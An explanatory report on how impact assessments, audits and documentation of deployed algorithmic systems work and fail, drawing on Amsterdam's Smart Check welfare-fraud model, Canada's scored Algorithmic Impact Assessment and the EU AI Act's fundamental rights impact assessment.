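# Impact assessments and audits of deployed AI systems: how they are designed and tested

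## Impact assessments, audits and documentation: what each one does

Impact assessments, audits and documentation requirements are ways to find out how a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system affects people and to hold its makers and users to account. An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how, and what its owners will do about it. An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria, using evidence that the auditor gathers or checks. Documentation is the written record of a system's purpose, data, tests, limits and changes.

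Fraud checks on benefit claims are the running example here because Amsterdam used all three instruments on one such system and then opened its files. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a machine-learning model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been choosing them by hand. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained and tested the model, Smart Check computed a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, and an application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. Amsterdam was both the provider of the system (the organisation that supplies it) and its deployer (the organisation that uses it on people). Elsewhere a company often supplies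 the software and a public body uses it.

### How the instruments differ

| | Impact assessment | Audit | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before use, with updates during it | Any stage; outside bias audits usually come after launch | From design onward |
| Usual author | Provider or deployer | Someone with a degree of independence from the developers | Provider or deployer |
| Evidence | Plans, forecasts, consultation | Tests, records, interviews | Design choices, data sources, test results |
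| Output | Likely effects, remedies, people responsible | A finding against criteria | A record that others can consult |
| In Amsterdam | Human rights assessment, talks with claimants | Bias tests on the model's errors | Technical files, entry in a public register |

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits from impact assessments by their output. An audit has to end in a determination a reader can act on, such as pass or fail, while an impact assessment can end in a ranked list of risks with reasons for the ranking. Canada's federal questionnaire, which converts answers into a risk score, falls somewhere between the two.

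The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) found people using "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely, for four different activities. "Audit" could mean a narrow test of one hypothesis, such as racial bias in a system's decisions, or a broad inspection of a system's legal compliance. "Impact assessment" could mean a forecast before launch or a study of effects afterwards. Timing matters because, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out, if an audit begins only after deployment, a faulty system can keep doing harm while its owner repairs it.

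Documentation provides information for impact assessments and audits but does not evaluate the system. In spring 2023 the Municipality of Amsterdam entered Smart Check in the Dutch government's public algorithm register, where it described the 15 data points, the use of historical data for training and its own analysis of bias. Register entries can also be ambiguous. In September 2025 the municipality listed a face-comparison system as in use, but the field for an impact assessment read "not filled in", so residents could not tell whether the city had skipped the assessment or failed to record it.

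### Three older practices

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 introduced the environmental impact assessment, in which specialists estimate how a project would change its surroundings compared with not building it. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparison of impact assessments across five fields, describes how litigation, legislation and scholarship widened the range of effects these assessments cover over the following decades, from chemical pollution to traffic and damage to archaeological sites.

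The narrow bias audit developed from field experiments on discrimination. Researchers sent employers identical job applications under different names and compared the replies, so any difference suggested that employers were responding to the applicant's perceived ethnicity or gender. Computer scientists adapted the method by giving a system chosen inputs and comparing its outputs, which they could do without seeing its code.

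Financial auditing is the model for the broader kind of audit. An independent accountant checks a company's statements against accounting standards so that investors and lenders can rely on them. Lam and colleagues apply this model to AI. Following the accountants' international rules, they say that a suitable criterion is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. They also say that it must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence. "The system wrongly flags equal shares of men and women, within a stated margin" could meet that requirement, but "the system is fair" does not.

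### From a concern to a consequence

An assessment or audit that holds anyone to account follows the same steps, whatever its origins. Someone raises a concern or makes a claim, someone chooses a criterion for judging it, and someone gathers evidence. Then come a judgement, a report and a consequence.

Amsterdam was concerned about discrimination after the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of defrauding the childcare benefit system, partly on the basis of profiling by an algorithm. The city chose to test whether its model had an equal "false positive share" across groups, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in that group. Staff ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The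 model failed because it was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. The data scientists then reweighted the training data until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost vanished, and the city went ahead with a live pilot. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model failed on bias again after nearly 1,600 live applications, and that the responsible city official told the council in November 2023 that he was stopping it.

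If any link breaks, people get a result they cannot use, however sound the other links are. The same case and a similar one in Rotterdam show most of the ways this can happen.

Nobody checks for a problem unless someone raises it as a concern. Amsterdam did not check whether its model treated parents differently, but Lighthouse Reports did and found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than others.

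Whether a model appears biased against a group can depend on the measure used. Amsterdam's original model wrongly flagged 17.68 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 percent of Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the city's measure. But among the people it flagged, the flag was wrong for 39.60 percent of the Dutch and 33.33 percent of the non-Dutch, so the Dutch fared worse on that measure. An auditor who calls the model biased or unbiased therefore needs to name the measure. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is a good example of setting criteria first. The Netherlands Court of Audit drew up basic requirements in 2021, because the government had none, and then examined nine algorithms against them.

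Evidence can be missing even when the tools to collect it exist. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's code included a script for testing whether the city's fraud score singled out people by gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had not used the script.

Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the auditee runs them and the auditor examines the results and procedures. Direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, but Lam and colleagues prefer verification for their framework, partly because it is cheaper at scale and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may not be independent enough to judge how rigorous the tests were. This argument holds only if the auditee reports its evidence honestly and completely.

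A judgement can also be broader than the evidence supports. After the reweighting, the manager of Amsterdam's pilot concluded that the team could continue "because it was fair". The team had corrected only for nationality, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women.

The auditor then writes a report, which often stays private. Lam and colleagues observe that most AI auditors publish neither their results nor their procedures, frequently because of confidentiality agreements with clients.

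The final link is a person or body with the power to act. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) call this body the forum. It receives an account from the organisation responsible, questions it and can demand changes. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had no power to demand changes. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and should end, but the city continued for another 20 months.

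### First, second and third parties

In Amsterdam, the city's own analysts did first-party work, because the city built and used the system. The consulting firm Deloitte did second-party work, reviewing the project under a €35,000 contract. Lighthouse Reports, working with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, did third-party work from outside.

Writers disagree about what makes an assessor a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for organisations with no contract with the developer. Data & Society adds that a third party sees only a system's outputs, while a hired second party also sees its inner workings. The Amsterdam case doesn't fit that distinction well, because the journalists received the model itself and the city ran their tests on protected data for them. Lam and colleagues count an auditor paid by the auditee as a third party if there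 are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, and according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), auditees pay for most third-party algorithmic audits today. The plainest usage is to call an assessor a third party if it is outside the organisations that build, sell or use the system, and to state its access and funding separately.

Insiders can catch faults before launch and usually see more of the system. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists other advantages that outsiders bring: a larger pool of people, expertise the provider lacks, freedom from the provider's conflicts of interest, and speed when a new problem appears.

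### A model on the bench and a system in use

The model in Smart Check turned 15 inputs into a number. The deployed system also included the 0.56 threshold, the people who happened to apply that summer, and the investigators and their legal powers. Testing the model alone could not show how the whole system would behave.

The reweighted model had appeared unbiased between nationalities on past applications, but in the live pilot, from June to August 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men, the reverse of the original pattern. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce. Lighthouse Reports could explain part of this. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the real population, so the threshold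 was probably too low. The reversal of the bias remains unexplained.

The rules for using a model can matter more than its accuracy. Rotterdam ranked all of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 people in an average year, drawn from the top tenth. Because the city selected people by rank, it would have investigated some of them even if no one had committed fraud.

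In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole from one component examined in isolation. They write about companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, where software, safeguards and user behaviour change so often that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply. A benefits model changes more slowly, but Amsterdam's result on past applications also rested on an unstated assumption that future applicants and investigations would resemble past ones.

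Data & Society points out that a system may do harm even when it works exactly as its designers specified, a problem that better testing cannot remove. For example, accurate face recognition can still deter people from attending a protest, and error rates do not measure that effect.

### Impacts stand in for harms

All assessors must therefore decide what to measure. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an "impact" is something people construct, a measure that institutions agree to treat as a proxy for harm so that they can compare cases and assign responsibility. Much later work relies on this argument.

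In an environmental assessment, for example, the assessor estimates how much more pollutant a river will contain with a project than without it, and that difference is the impact. The harms are illness, spoiled crops and the loss of a place to swim, which the assessor does not measure directly. In Data & Society's hiring example, the impact might be a gap in error rates between men and women, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job.

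An impact can be constructed and still be real, and institutions have good reason to want such measures. When Menlo Park in California considered a new development, consultants expressed its effects on schools, policing and employment as a single figure, the cost or gain to the city budget, which let councillors weigh the effects against one another. The danger is that a measure may be a poor proxy for the harm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool for screening reports of child abuse predicted whether a child would be referred again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. Both outcomes depend on what agencies and neighbours do, so the records miss abuse that nobody reports and include many entries for families under heavy official scrutiny. Metcalf and colleagues also cite a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned on its role in Myanmar, where violence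 had driven some 650,000 Rohingya to Bangladesh. The consultants listed impacts on rights such as security and privacy but did not mention the refugee crisis.

Amsterdam's false positive share has the same limits. It counts wrongful investigations and is used to spread them evenly, but it counts a letter about missing paperwork the same as an unannounced home visit. It also doesn't address the Participation Council's main objection. The Council's members argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

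Metcalf and colleagues argue that it is hard to judge whether an assessment has captured enough of the harms, because a good assessment detects the possible harms, but the way to learn what those are is to conduct an assessment. They call this circle the assessor's regress. They think that only a legitimate forum can break it, by bringing technical experts, regulators and affected people to a consensus on what to count. The Amsterdam case shows a difficulty with this remedy. After three meetings the claimants' representatives wanted no system at all, so agreement on better measures would not have met their objection. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) add in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that assessing even well-chosen impacts does not necessarily mean addressing harms.

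### Valid, reliable, effective

The gap between impact and harm is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Rotterdam trained its model on cases that staff had labelled as fraud, but the label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception, so measuring how well the model predicted the label would have been a poor test of how well it found fraudsters.

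Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements, or different assessors, give the same result. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions stayed substantively the same. Even a perfectly reliable test may lack validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing.

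An assessment or audit is effective if it changes decisions or reduces harm. This is often hard to establish because several pressures act at once. For example, Rotterdam suspended its fraud score in 2021. An article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund links the suspension to outside auditors, who had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The city told Lighthouse Reports that internal assessments had uncovered bias it could not eliminate. Both accounts may be true, and neither shows how much the outside audit contributed to the suspension.

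The pilot's results led Amsterdam to abandon the model. It is less certain that claimants are better off, because the city returned to selection by caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

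## Scored questionnaires: how Canada's assessment tool sets a risk level

Canadian federal departments have less freedom than Amsterdam, which chose its own tests for Smart Check and decided when to stop. Before a department uses an automated system to make or support a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests, it must fill in a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers add up to a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must provide.

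The obligation comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is binding on federal departments. It took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules across the government, maintains both the directive and the questionnaire. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples of the decisions covered, including whether someone is eligible for benefits and whether to investigate someone's conduct, so a Canadian version of Smart Check would have needed an assessment.

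### From answers to a level

A department completes the questionnaire twice, first at the start of design, when the result can still guide the work, and again just before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system it built. It must publish the final results on the government's open data portal and update them both on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* divides the questions as follows.

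| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, people served | 10 | 22 |
| System: capabilities, developer, who answers for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm: how explainable it is, whether it learns in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision: what kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact: rights, health, income, reversibility | 20 | 52 |
| Data: personal information, security, bias | 16 | 55 |
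| Total for risk | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| Total for mitigation | 41 | 77 |

Each answer has a fixed number of points. According to the guide that accompanies the tool's source code, programmers write the points into the label of each answer. In the guide's example, the label "item1-3" belongs to a "yes" worth three points and "item2-0" to a "no" worth none. The Government of Canada publishes the source code, so anyone can look up how many points an answer is worth.

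The points from the 65 risk questions make up the raw impact score, and those from the other 41 questions make up the mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 61.6 points, or 80 percent of its maximum, the department takes 15 percent off the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score of 169, determines the risk level.

A system with 95 risk points out of 169 scores 56 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the department's safeguards earn 61 mitigation points, or 79 percent of the maximum, the risk score is not reduced. With 62 points, or 80.5 percent, the risk score drops from 95 to 80.75, which is 48 percent of 169, and the system moves to Level II.

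The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance claims give a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a final score of 30, at Level I. The final score equals the raw score, as the rule requires, because 29 points are less than 80 percent of the maximum mitigation score, whether measured against the present maximum or the 2024 maximum of 46. In 2024, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had fewer questions and a maximum risk score of 126. Because the maximums have changed, assessments from different years can be compared only by percentage. Thirty points were 24 percent of the maximum risk score in 2024, close to the upper limit of Level I, and are 18 percent today.

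### What each level requires

At every risk level, the department must consult its lawyers before development starts, test the system, monitor its outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Other duties depend on the score. Most of those in the table come from *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, three officials at the Secretariat.

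| Level | Share of maximum | Points out of 169 | Duties that depend on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | 0–43 | No peer review or public notice |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 | Review by at least one expert, public notice, an explanation of any refusal |
| III: high | 51–75% | 86–127 | As Level II, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | 128–169 | As Level III, with at least two expert reviewers |

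The points column assumes rounding to the nearest whole percent, because the Secretariat publishes the ranges only in whole percentages. Bitar and colleagues also list a contingency plan as a requirement at Levels III and IV. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed dropping that requirement from the directive because its security policy already covered it.

In the worked example, the 62nd mitigation point would remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. The department would still need one expert reviewer.

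None of the four levels bans a system. A department with a Level IV system must apply more safeguards, but the score does not require it to abandon the project. In its fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed prohibiting unacceptable uses through a list in a separate policy. One example was police action against individuals based only on a predicted probability of crime.

### Weights, cut-offs and unknown answers

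The Secretariat's officials set the weights. In March 2024 two of them, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, explained the process to the World Privacy Forum, a research organisation. According to Kaye, in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, they decide how many points a question deserves by judging its significance relative to the other questions. The use of personal data, for example, adds points. Kaye does not describe any calibration against harms that past systems caused. The weights are therefore based on informed opinion about what matters, and a score of 56 percent does not measure the probability or amount of harm.

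Questions about data can contribute 55 points, slightly more than the 52 available for impact on people. Low scores in some parts of the questionnaire can also offset a very high score in another. A system with the worst possible score on every impact question and on the type of decision, but no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 percent, and fall in Level II. Such a system is unlikely, since one that can seriously damage someone's rights will usually get points for its data and algorithm too. Setting a minimum level for any system with a severe impact on rights, whatever its total, would prevent this offsetting.

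A department could also earn the full deduction without any points for consultation. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and the other measures are worth 67, which is more than the 62 needed. In Amsterdam, the most basic objection to Smart Check had come out of consultation.

As on any scale divided into bands, one point can change the outcome, and a system with 85 points will always face lighter duties than one with 86. The mitigation threshold has a larger effect, because a single point there takes more than 14 points off a raw score of 95. The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and only for raw scores of 44 to 50, 86 to 100 and 128 to 150. Departments with scores in those ranges have a strong reason to find one more safeguard, which may be what the Secretariat wants, but they have an equally strong reason to describe an existing safeguard generously.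 A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would weaken both incentives.

The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who do not know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns the least credit, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the team with the 95-point system did not know the answers to questions worth 10 of those points, it would record 85 and be assigned Level II. A team that had investigated the same system thoroughly would be assigned Level III and have to meet more requirements.

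The instruction makes some sense at the start of design, when many answers are undecided and the team can still fill the gaps in the second assessment. But the Secretariat makes no exception for the second assessment, when a missing answer is more worrying. Giving unknown risks the highest score would encourage teams to find the answers, but it would also place some early projects in risk levels that are too high.

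Teams can also experiment with the form. An older version of the Government of Canada's online questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, keeps the answers in the user's own browser, and under the accompanying instructions, people can use it as often as they need. A design team can see which changes would lower the risk score before it writes any code. A team could also try different answers until the risk level dropped, since only the final version has to be public.

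### The case for a score

Despite these faults, a score has advantages over a written report in which the assessors decide how to rank the risks. Every department answers the same questions under the same weights, so it cannot just declare that its own system deserves lighter treatment. The results page shows how the system got its risk level, which gives critics something specific to dispute. The fixed questions and weights make the calculation consistent, but they do not establish reliability, meaning that two teams assessing the same system would give the same answers.

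The form is also quick to fill in. The older online version had about 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes, while the current one has 106. Most of the work comes beforehand, when a department collects information about its data sources, the people affected and how staff will use the output. Even so, a method that takes hours or days can cover many more systems than one that takes a team of consultants several months.

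A quick questionnaire is useful because the duties rise with the score. The employment insurance system, at Level I, needed no outside expert. If every minor tool required a full review, departments would have to spread a limited number of qualified reviewers across all of them, and the systems that affect people most would get less attention.

Publication may be the most valuable part of the process for outsiders. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia who has criticised the assessments, told Kaye about one for a tool that sorts applications to an international youth work programme. The immigration department had attached its gender-based analysis, a study of how the tool affects people of different sexes, ages and backgrounds. Lawyers had asked for such documents before with little success. For those with clients applying, the analysis was far more informative than a score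 between 0 and 169, because it showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

Deshaies told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments often ran the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped for the task. Both officials recommended teams that combine legal, technical and subject expertise. Departments do not have to work with the Secretariat's team on their answers, but Deshaies thought that those that did produced stronger assessments.

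### Who checks the answers

The main outside check is peer review, which the directive requires from Level II upwards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) sets out the procedure. Reviewers first compare the questionnaire's answers with the evidence to confirm the level. If they find a discrepancy that requires a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it, because everything else depends on the level. They then examine the data, fairness, privacy, security, the model and the arrangements for managing risk. The suggested time for a review is one to three months.

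This is mostly what Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, but they do not have to reproduce its results. They write a report with recommendations, and the department is expected to consider publishing a response that gives its commitments or its reasons for rejecting advice. Before launch, the department must publish either the complete review or a plain-language summary, which it writes in consultation with the reviewer.

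The department also selects the reviewers, may pay them, and judges whether their conflicts of interest are acceptable. The guide lists payment and institutional ties as possible conflicts, and recommends experts from outside the department who have had no part in the project. Reviewers can come from universities, civil society, companies or other public bodies. A reviewer from another federal agency still works for the same government as the department.

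A larger gap is that systems at Level I, the bottom of the scale, get no peer reviewer. Peer reviewers check whether a department has chosen the right level, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to reach Level I also avoids the review that could catch the mistake. The threshold is 43 points, and the rule on unknown answers makes it easier to stay below it. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme has to approve the assessment, and the public can read it, but neither has the same access to the evidence as a peer reviewer.

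### The visa triage system

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary resident visa applications from abroad into tiers by complexity. The software also automatically decides that some applicants meet the eligibility rules. An officer still checks whether each applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision, including every refusal. The department assessed the system at Level II.

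In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared that assessment and its peer review with what applicants wrote online. They coded both official documents by hand, using a framework that separates bureaucratic process, human discretion and the algorithm. In September 2025 they also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, the oldest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers read and coded the posts in the three topics specifically about temporary visas, which made up about 5 percent of the collection, or roughly 160 posts.

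The official documents describe many safeguards, including bias tests, audit trails and a log of cases in which officers overrode the system. But only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer, and the assessment repeatedly states that the supporting material is not public. It describes the department as having a process for testing bias but doesn't report what the tests found. It also gives little detail about which facts determine an applicant's tier.

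The National Research Council, a federal research agency, carried out the peer review. It identified the model as a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, and praised the approach as "excellent, simple and clear", but also recommended trying more complex models. The immigration department kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain. The review mainly covered the modelling and included little on how officers make decisions, so it left much of the deployed system unexamined.

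Applicants saw almost none of this clarity. In the first group of posts, people who had received standard refusal letters tried to work out what had been missing. One said a friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover in Canada and was refused for insufficient finances. Others gave advice from their own cases, such as providing proof of owning property or having a job to return to. In the second group, applicants compared waiting times, and some reported more than 390 days. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would count against them later. In the third group, applicants asked about strategy, such as whether a US visa would speed things up or whether a family should apply together.

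Das and colleagues conclude that the model is explainable to officials and reviewers, but that applicants have to guess at the criteria. They also conclude that the assessment covers bias mainly in terms of gender, although applicants from different countries believe they are treated differently, and that it leaves out the burden of waiting.

The questionnaire's impact section covers how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed, but not the harm of waiting for one. Someone who waits a year may miss a wedding or a birth, which a later approval cannot restore. Because the system speeds up routine applications, it may be most helpful to applicants who already had the least to fear, though the study did not measure waiting times with and without it.

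The concern about nationality has some indirect support, since the document Tao found showed that country of origin affected categories in another of the department's tools. But the Reddit posts cannot show that the visa system treated anyone unfairly. The researchers say that the posts do not represent public opinion, and deleted posts are missing. Applicants rarely mentioned an algorithm. Officers write the refusals, and long waits can have many causes, so the study is better evidence of questions missing from the assessment than of the software's effects.

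Das and colleagues also see a mismatch between the overall "moderate" level and the department's claim that the system has "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. Both can appear in one assessment because the level adds up points from six areas, and rights are only part of one area. The department justified its low rating for rights by saying that the software only sorts applications, automates only positive findings and follows the law.

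### The government's own reviews

The Secretariat originally had to review the directive every six months and now must do so every two years. The first review led to amendments in 2021 and the second to guidance on how to interpret the rules. The third, in 2022 and 2023, was more critical. Bitar and colleagues found that departments had published only five assessments since the directive took effect. They suggested this was because few systems were new enough to qualify, the pandemic had drawn staff away, and some departments may not have known about the directive. The Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action, although the rules allowed penalties in severe cases.

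The officials also found gaps in the duties themselves. Departments had to test their data for bias but not the models they trained on it. They had to obtain a peer review, but they could keep it private, and no rule specified when it should take place. The directive did not protect federal employees from automated decisions about themselves, and departments did not have to explain why they wanted to automate. After consulting more than 30 groups, the government closed many of these gaps in April 2023. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments widened the directive's scope, strengthened the rules on bias testing and peer review, and added questions about the reasons for automation.

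By 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. This total does not show how many departments comply, because there is no count of the systems that should have had an assessment. The government has since started a public AI register that could help with such a count, although officials compiled it partly from the assessments themselves.

Compliance became a main theme of the fourth review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report before a system launches, confirming that it meets the directive, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary of these reports. It also proposed new questions, including whether a system relies on facts that could stand in for protected characteristics such as race, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly selected or overlooked someone.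 The amendments of June 2025 made senior officials more accountable, made the questions more detailed and gave departments more space to explain impacts.

A signed report can show that someone senior has accepted responsibility for the answers, but not that the answers are right or that the resulting duties protect anyone. During the third review, stakeholders asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to examine how effective its existing requirements were. It could do this by comparing complaints, overturned decisions and error rates across systems at different risk levels, to see whether higher scores go with more harm and whether the extra safeguards reduce it.

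## Rights-based and open-ended impact assessments

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to explain in writing, before they first use a system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. These rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and include privacy, equal treatment and access to a court. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, which converts a department's answers into points, the fundamental rights impact assessment has no total score, so its value depends on the reasons the deployer gives.

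### Who must assess, and from when

Most duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, concern "high-risk" systems. Article 27 requires some organisations that use these systems to assess the effect on people's rights. It covers the high-risk uses in the Act's third annex, such as employment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, but not critical infrastructure. Public bodies must carry out the assessment, and so must private organisations that provide public services. Banks and insurers must do it when they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Other private companies have no such duty, even when they screen job applicants with the same software as a city council.

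A benefit-fraud score would probably be covered, because the annex includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but not those that profile individuals. A personal risk score is a form of profiling, so it would not be exempt even if it were only used to pick files for a human investigator. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), counts decisions on who receives public benefits among the sensitive areas in which AI can profoundly affect rights.

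The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but that July the European Union adopted an amending regulation, often called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the third annex, including Article 27, to 2 December 2027. Legislators delayed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

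The rules for systems already in use by then depend on who uses them. A bank that launches a credit score in November 2027 needs no assessment unless the system's design later changes significantly. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society groups led by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), warns that this gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. Public authorities must bring even their older systems into line by 2 August 2030. A city that started using a fraud score in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before assessing it. The assessment could at least draw on real complaints and error rates, whereas an assessment before launch has to rely on forecasts.

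### Six elements, applied to a fraud score

Article 27 lists six things the assessment must contain. The right-hand column shows what a city would have to write about a system like Amsterdam's Smart Check.

| Element | For a benefit-fraud score |
|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's process, and how the system fits into it | Which applications the model scores, which score triggers an investigation, what investigators may do |
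| (b) Period and frequency of use | Whether the model scores each application once or all recipients repeatedly, and for how long |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, their partners and children, groups that earlier checks treated worse |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful investigations, unequal errors, intrusion into the home, late payments |
| (e) Human oversight | Who can overrule a flag, at what point, and with what information |
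| (f) Measures if the harm occurs | Who can stop the system, how claimants complain, how the city repairs the damage |

Element (a) is about the process, so the city would have to describe the home visits as well as the model's 15 inputs.

Frequency, element (b), can matter as much as accuracy. Smart Check scored new applications, whereas Rotterdam ranked all its recipients. Suppose a model wrongly flags an honest person 5 percent of the time. If it scores that person every month and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful flag in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a person's circumstances change slowly, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged than under independence, but the same people would be flagged repeatedly.

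The groups listed under (c) determine what the city goes on to test. If Amsterdam had listed families with children as an affected group, it would have had a reason to check how its model treated parents.

Under (d), an entry such as "risk of bias" is too vague to act on. A useful entry states who could be harmed, how, and by which step of the process. The deployer must consider the information the provider supplies, but a software company cannot know how a particular city conducts its home visits. The city may also lack the data to detect unequal treatment. The amending regulation allows deployers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, but they are not obliged to run such a check. They may use sensitive data only if other data will not work, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

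Human oversight (e) protects people only if it comes before the harm. In Amsterdam a person investigated every flagged application and decided the outcome, but the investigation itself harmed honest claimants. Having an official review each flag before anyone opened an investigation would have protected them better. Oversight also depends on staff who understand the system. The amending regulation softened the duty to train them. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must support its development. EDRi expects this change to make the assessments worse.

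A complaints procedure under element (f) is of little use to people who don't know they have grounds to complain. Rotterdam's residents, for example, could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

### What happens to the finished assessment

The deployer sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval, and no finding automatically rules out using the system. Another provision requires public authorities to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, so outsiders will usually see less than the regulator.

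The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment was adopted, reports that several countries had not yet appointed regulatory authorities. Under the amended Act, equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can request the documents they need through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. EDRi argues that this indirect route makes access harder, especially for bodies that monitor the police and migration authorities. The amending regulation preserves any power that equality and rights bodies have under other laws to ask the deployer directly.

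Deployers have much discretion after launch. The EU AI Act requires them to update the assessment if they consider that one of the six elements has changed, but sets no schedule for checking. Smart Check's errors reversed direction during a three-month pilot, which would have made element (d) out of date, and the city knew this only because it was measuring them. In "similar cases" a deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work when two offices use the same system in the same way, but it is riskier when they act on its results differently, for example if one city sends a letter to the people it flags and another sends an investigator to their homes.

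### How grave, how likely, how many, how reversible

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 27 does not specify how to judge either one.

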